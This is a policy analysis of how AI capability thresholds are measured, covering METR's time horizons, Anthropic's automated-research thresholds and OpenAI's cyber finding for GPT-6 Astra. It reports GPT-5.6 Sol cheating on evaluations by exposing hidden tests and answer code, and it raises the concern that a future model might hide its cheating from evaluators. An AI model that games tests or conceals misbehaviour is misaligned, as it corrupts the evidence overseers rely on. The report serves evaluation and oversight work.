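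Testing more often is the more dependable remedy, because the developer controls the testing schedule but not the rate of progress. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 19 percent in a month. However, monthly tests would have to be largely automated, and Anthropic's experience suggests that rushed evaluators draw out less of a model's ability. The developer could run a fixed set of quick tests every month to look for sudden changes, and give slower studies the time they need. If a quick test shows a jump, the developer can hold back further training or release until the slower studies are done, so that the margin doesn't shrink in the meantime.

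## METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Forecasts of how fast AI abilities grow often rely on time horizons. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure is appealing as a capability trigger because a policy could set a threshold in hours and test models against it. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

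### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. When METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate, often from an expert. A model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

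METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to these results, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the estimated chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half for any β.

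Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 half-hour tasks, 5 of 10 two-hour tasks and 2 of 10 eight-hour tasks. A curve with *h* at two hours and β at 1 fits all three results exactly, so the model's 50 percent time horizon is two hours and its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always passed about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third.

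### Three ways to count cheating

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

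| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is almost six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

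Whether a policy requires stronger safeguards for Sol could depend on how METR scores the cheating runs. Suppose the policy's threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours. The same runs on the same tasks would put Sol well below the threshold under METR's standard rule, but above it if METR discarded the cheating runs or counted them as successes.

The policy would also have to specify which part of the interval must reach the threshold. If the developer must apply safeguards unless it can rule out 40 hours, it would have to apply them even under the lowest estimate, because that estimate's interval reaches 40. If the whole interval must be above 40, it would not have to apply them under either of the first two estimates. A burden of proof like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy would therefore have made the scoring decision matter less, but it would also have led to more false alarms.

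No scoring rule is right for every threat. A run in which Sol cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly, so the standard rule of counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. That rule still makes sense for a threshold about automated research, since a system that fakes its results is not doing the research. For a threshold about cyber attacks, the same rule could hide the danger, because finding a hidden flaw in the test environment is close to the ability the threshold concerns. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It also raises a model's estimate if the model cheats mostly where it would otherwise fail.

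A better remedy is to repair the tasks and rerun them. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. But a full evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people review the suspicious runs.

### Too few long tasks

METR would have had trouble measuring Sol even if the model had not cheated. The suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30, so METR could only infer whether a model had reached a 40-hour threshold by extending the curve beyond the longest task.

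That inference is fragile when a model passes most of the longest tasks. In the invented example below, each model attempts ten tasks of each length.

| Invented model | Half-hour tasks passed | Two-hour tasks passed | Eight-hour tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 hours |
| B | 8 | 7 | 6 | About 24 hours |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7 | About 490 hours |

Model C passed one more task than model B, but its estimated time horizon is 20 times as long. The test has no tasks hard enough to show where either model starts to fail more often than it succeeds, so the estimate depends on a small difference in the slope of the curve.

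Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this limit in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

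The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. When METR (2026) compared such estimates with measured times in March, it calculated that 80 percent of them were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily take five. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

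Adding more long tasks does make the estimates more precise. The January suite had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the original, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling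 time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. If a trigger were set at a working week, or about 40 hours, whether a model reached it would again depend on the width of the interval and the treatment of cheating.

### What the error bar includes

METR's published interval covers sampling error, the chance that a different set of similar tasks or another round of attempts would have given a different result. METR estimates this error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some repeat and others are left out, and fits the curve again. The middle 95 percent of the resulting estimates form the interval. The interval has often spanned a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models.

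Small test sets give wide intervals. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* independent tasks is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. With a success rate of 50 percent on 14 tasks, the interval extends about 26 percentage points each way.

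The formula breaks down for even smaller sets. If a model passes all five tasks in a set, its estimated standard error is zero, as if its score were certain. But a model with a true success rate of 48 percent would pass all five about one time in 40.

The 228 tasks are not independent either. They come from about 80 families, and a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others, so they provide less information than unrelated tasks would. METR allows for this by drawing whole families first and giving each task in a large family less weight. Small task sets are even less useful for testing high reliability. A January note by METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

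The second kind of uncertainty comes from choices about the statistical curve and scoring. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. For a strong AI model, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent success at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

In the same analysis, METR tried marking every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, which had failed a few of them. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because the failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved the 50 percent point to longer tasks. An estimate that can fall when performance improves is a problem for a developer comparing a model with a threshold.

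Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Leaving out public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, mostly because of a few research tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop reflected how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Estimates of how long tasks take people also depend on choices about method. In November, the forum analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people's failed attempts as well as their successes, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

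METR found that most of the alternatives it tried gave estimates inside the published interval. This is some reassurance about the curve, though it is partly because the intervals are so wide. The treatment of cheating made a much bigger difference. Under the standard rule, the interval ended at 40 hours, and both of the other estimates for Sol were far outside it.

The growth trend is more dependable than any single estimate, because an error that affects every model in the same way doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Time horizons are therefore more useful for setting a warning margin than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

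Even for margins, equal multiples may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

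### From test tasks to real work

The third kind of uncertainty comes from the gap between the test tasks and real work, and adding more similar tasks would not reduce it. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The people METR times are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time. Horizons also vary by field. In its January note, METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models perceive images poorly.

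Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely require careful use of a scarce resource. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This criticism applies more strongly to broad economic forecasts than to a safeguard trigger based on a narrow technical ability, because an attacker can often pick a problem with a clear sign of success, such as gaining access to a machine.

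Developers have begun to publish evidence from real AI research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore probably no more than a few hours for this work, while press reports at the time put it at about a week for the best models on METR's tasks.

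*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success at 16 minutes, about one thirty-third of what Naam gets by extending METR's trend. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's data himself and inferred the METR figure from another index. Part of the gap also comes from METR's use of people who don't know the project. Even so, a 40-hour result on the test would be weak evidence that a model could replace a researcher for a week.

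The November update addresses this gap with tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are more relevant to automated research, but people have to grade them, so the results take longer and are more open to dispute.

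### How METR judged Sol's risk

METR did not trust its own time horizons for Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. METR therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

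When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it cited a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, as part of its case that the model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5. METR could not use Sol's time horizon this way because the estimate was too uncertain.

The conclusion seems reasonable because the threshold was so far away. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that, under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Neither of those models could run an AI company's research alone. But if the threshold had been 40 hours on METR's scale, Sol's closeness to the other leading models would not have shown whether it had crossed the threshold, since the interval for Mythos Preview already extended past 40 hours.

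METR also depended on OpenAI for part of the evidence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before the post was published. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

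METR found some reassurance in the cheating because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI detected and reported incidents from its own use of the model. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if a future model cheated much less, because the model might have learned to hide it. A low rate of detected cheating would make the time horizon easier to calculate, but evaluators would have to check that they were not counting hidden cheating as success.

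## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

METR could conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to automate AI research because Sol was so far below that threshold. Anthropic had set a much lower threshold, the ability to do a junior researcher's work, and by late 2025 it could no longer show with its tests that its models were below it, so it turned to surveys of its staff. In 2026 it also began to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress, which is the subject of a second threshold.

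Both thresholds address a feedback loop. If AI systems do a large share of AI research, better systems arrive sooner and do even more of it. Dangerous abilities could then appear faster than developers can test for them or prepare safeguards.

### The two thresholds

In March 2025 Anthropic split its thresholds for AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It reaches the higher level if it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute. Evaluators can try to test for the lower level by giving a model a junior employee's tasks, but for the higher level they have to measure the whole company's progress.

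When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described the higher threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which models improve or only doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, and said the new wording did not significantly change the substance.

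According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force from July has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

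### Why twice the productivity is not twice the progress

Effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of a developer's methods, so the growth rates of the two add:

g = g_C + g_M

Here g is the overall rate of progress, g_C is the part from training compute and g_M is the part from better methods. For AI to double g while g_C stays the same, the part from methods must rise to g_C + 2g_M, which is 2 + g_C ÷ g_M times its old rate. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

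Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Improving methods three times as fast then takes nine times as much research labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she puts the increase needed at four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain.

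Under the same assumptions, if AI makes every researcher twice as productive, methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. If methods supply half of all progress, overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast. The company would have crossed the threshold if it refers to researcher productivity, but would be only a fifth of the way to it on Anthropic's reading.

Large productivity gains can therefore still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each line of code was as useful as before, researchers' effective output more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, an increase of a little over twofold is far below the tenfold increase that Cotra thinks is needed to double progress.

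### From test suites to staff surveys

Anthropic's first indicators for AI R&D-4 were automated tests built from short research and engineering tasks. The tests could show that a model was below the threshold but not that it had reached it, since a model that passed might still be unable to plan a project, or to notice after a week that it had been working on the wrong problem. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic's models were scoring near the maximum on all of these tests, and the tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

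Anthropic then relied more on the opinions of employees who used the model heavily. For the Opus 4.5 system card, it surveyed 18 of them about their productivity. The median estimate was that the model made them twice as productive, but a few very high estimates raised the mean to more than three times as productive. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether better software and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

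The question about replacement closely matches the threshold, and the people answering it knew both the model and the job. But there were only 16 of them, and even if they had been a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues taking the opposite view. A majority also can't settle whether a model can do a job, because one employee who has found a better way to use it may be right when the other 15 are wrong, as with any other elicitation gap.

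The productivity figures are harder to interpret. In *wunan's shortform*, the forum commentator wunan did not believe the twofold median, citing an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median change in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt answers of that size.

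METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the danger from automated research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic survey more people, reframe the questions and offer more finely graded answers. It also asked for other sources of evidence that would give earlier warning. The survey changes would reduce noise, but the survey would still measure the opinions of Anthropic's own employees.

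### The sabotage risk report

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, crossing the threshold would have required the company to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how it had reduced them. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 along with the February statement, so it did the work that crossing the threshold would have required while maintaining that no model had crossed it.

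This resembles the precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4, except that Anthropic now said the model was below the threshold and tied the report to a separate promise. That promise depended on whether a new model "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5. This is easier to judge than whether a model can replace a researcher, because Anthropic can compare the two models directly.

The arrangement is sensible but limited. A sabotage report directly addresses the danger by examining whether a model would secretly work against the company and what would stop it. This is useful to know whether or not the model could do a junior researcher's job. Outsiders could also examine the reports. METR's *Featured Research* lists its reviews of a pilot sabotage report in October 2025 and of the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026.

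But writing a report is much less burdensome than most safeguards. A company can write one for every model without slowing down, so the approach is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if doubt about a threshold called for something more demanding. The approach also did not fix the indicator. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had made the right decision about that model through a process that was "breaking down" and might fail for its successors.

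The two thresholds also left a gap between them. In its review of the February report, METR raised the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could be dangerous too. A model that couldn't replace a junior researcher might still make many existing researchers much faster.

### Measuring the pace

Anthropic and METR produced several estimates in the second half of 2026, and they measured different things.

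In September Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. This is a practical way to classify a large amount of work, but Anthropic developed both the rater and the system being rated, so they may have the same blind spots.

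In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR then published the most detailed study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys and the company's own analyses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

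METR's main published indicator is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

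| Measure | What it covers | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | Share of research work that Claude leads under supervision | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's models |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Lasting speed-up attributable to AI | No sustained doubling | Anthropic |
| METR's assessment, October | Speed of progress on well-specified tasks, whatever the cause | About 2 times the earlier rate | METR staff |

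According to thezvi, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Someone who could see only the released models would have had weaker evidence of a change.

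### Where the estimates can agree

The index and METR's figure are compatible, although they look far apart. Suppose the work that Claude now leads used to take 26 percent of the researchers' time and now takes none. The researchers would get about 1.35 times as much done, and overall progress would speed up by less than that. But Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people and much less from AI working alone. The index leaves out most of that assistance because it covers only the work that Claude leads.

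The Opus 5.5 card and METR's assessment can also both be right, because the card concerns only the speed-up from AI, while METR's headline figure includes every cause. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate.

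At 1.7, Anthropic was below the threshold if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace of progress. But Cotra reads the July wording as requiring overall progress to double, with AI as the plausible cause. On that reading, the relevant figure is 1.9, with an interval that includes 2. Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Where they conflict

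One dispute is over the baseline. METR compared the past year with the 19 months before it, and noted that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than estimated, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Across different methods of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, a considerably wider range than the statistical interval.

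The threshold also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Developers can train models most easily on these tasks because a computer can check the answers. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader and messier work, where the same models might be improving at closer to the old rate. But it also noted that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

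The staff reports are more dramatic than the benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her calculated figure of ten. The match is limited evidence, because she also considers figures well above or below ten plausible, and because people are poor judges of their own gains from AI.

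*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

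No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was firmer than the evidence supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration. Around the start of November, Anthropic itself said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra, who quotes the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

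METR also reported considerable disagreement within its team. Its estimate of a doubling was the view of most of the staff who worked on the project, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The team had found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information.

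Outsiders can't settle these disagreements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind its view that AI was the main cause. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors and risk giving them "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a real drawback, since the threshold exists to limit the danger of a faster race. It also means the evidence becomes more sensitive, and so harder to publish, as a company nears the threshold.

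### What a late answer would cost

The August dispute would matter less if Anthropic already had the corresponding safeguards in place. By the time it reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. While a company is still building these safeguards, whether the factor is judged to be 1.9 or 2.1 determines how long it may go on without them.

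A sustained rate also takes a long time to measure. METR needed about a year of benchmark scores to estimate one, and the interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The July wording partly allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic *expects* as well as one it has observed. This gives earlier warning but relies more on forecasts.

Detecting this threshold late is especially harmful because faster progress shrinks the warning margins for every other danger. If an ability that used to double every four months now doubles every two, it grows eightfold in the six months between tests instead of 2.8-fold. A developer that missed the acceleration would keep using margins in biology and cyber security that were far too small.

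### Who decides

Anthropic officially decides whether the threshold has been crossed, with more outside scrutiny than before. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and the Trust approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish a different verdict, as METR did, but they can't make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

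Expert judgement is probably unavoidable for this threshold. No test can show what share of a company's progress AI has caused, because nobody can rerun the year without AI. The experts therefore need access to the evidence and some independence from the company, and outsiders need a way to tell how good the experts' judgement is. METR had access, and its agreement let it state its highest-level conclusions and reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The public saw METR's conclusions but had to trust it for most of the reasons, more than METR considered ideal.

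Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that six METR staff will have this access. McCandlish said the November assessment was a separate project that began earlier.

Evaluators who stay inside the company could follow the pace from month to month and see new models before release. They could also compare the public version of a risk report with the private one before publication, which might have changed the wording of the August report. They would still not be fully independent, because, as Mother Jones notes, their access depends on company policy. The article adds that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, and it contrasts this with the stricter standards for bank examiners. Evaluators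 who can lose access over an unwelcome verdict have some reason to be cautious about giving one, though METR's criticism of the August report suggests that it was willing to do so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help (Amodei, 2026). Setting those limits would require an agreed way to measure speed, so legislators would have to choose the baseline and the tasks, and decide whether to count only the part due to AI. With METR's figures, those choices can change whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

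## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cyber security, the highest in the company's policy. It had announced 25 days earlier that it could not rule this out. Anthropic never published an answer to the same kind of doubt about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. OpenAI was able to settle the question about Astra because it could test the model on a task very close to the dangerous one.

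### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose areas where it believed tests could track the danger and where AI could cause "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds.

A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could enable a new kind of attack. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

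In cyber security, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can, "without human intervention", find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
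- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

Neither condition contains a number, so someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and which targets count as hardened. OpenAI first runs automated tests, on which certain scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order deeper studies, such as attacks supervised by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

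### Two earlier precautions

OpenAI had twice applied High safeguards without proof that a model needed them. The first case was ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, but it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and released it with the High safeguards in place. The company had announced its preparations a month earlier.

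That evidence was still missing more than a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again treats the model as High in biology "precautionarily" and notes that further laboratory studies of uplift may change the conclusion.

The second case was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. Its models' scores on security puzzles had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, and OpenAI had begun planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". But the puzzles mostly test separate skills, so a high score did not prove that a model could carry out a whole operation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the High safeguards and strengthened its cyber protections with each later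 launch.

In both cases the precaution mainly affected how OpenAI released the model. With Astra it also affected training, because the threshold in doubt was Critical.

### From doubt to a finding

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. Astra was not involved, but when the first Astra results came in, OpenAI was already tightening its research systems because of the incident.

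On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

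On 18 August, a significant number of projects and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

When the release began on 3 September, only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions. Vetted defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses most requests to help build attacks.

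### The evidence that moved the finding

In ExploitBench, one of the automated tests, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

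Other tests also showed a large improvement. Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, ran two of them.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack scenario at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
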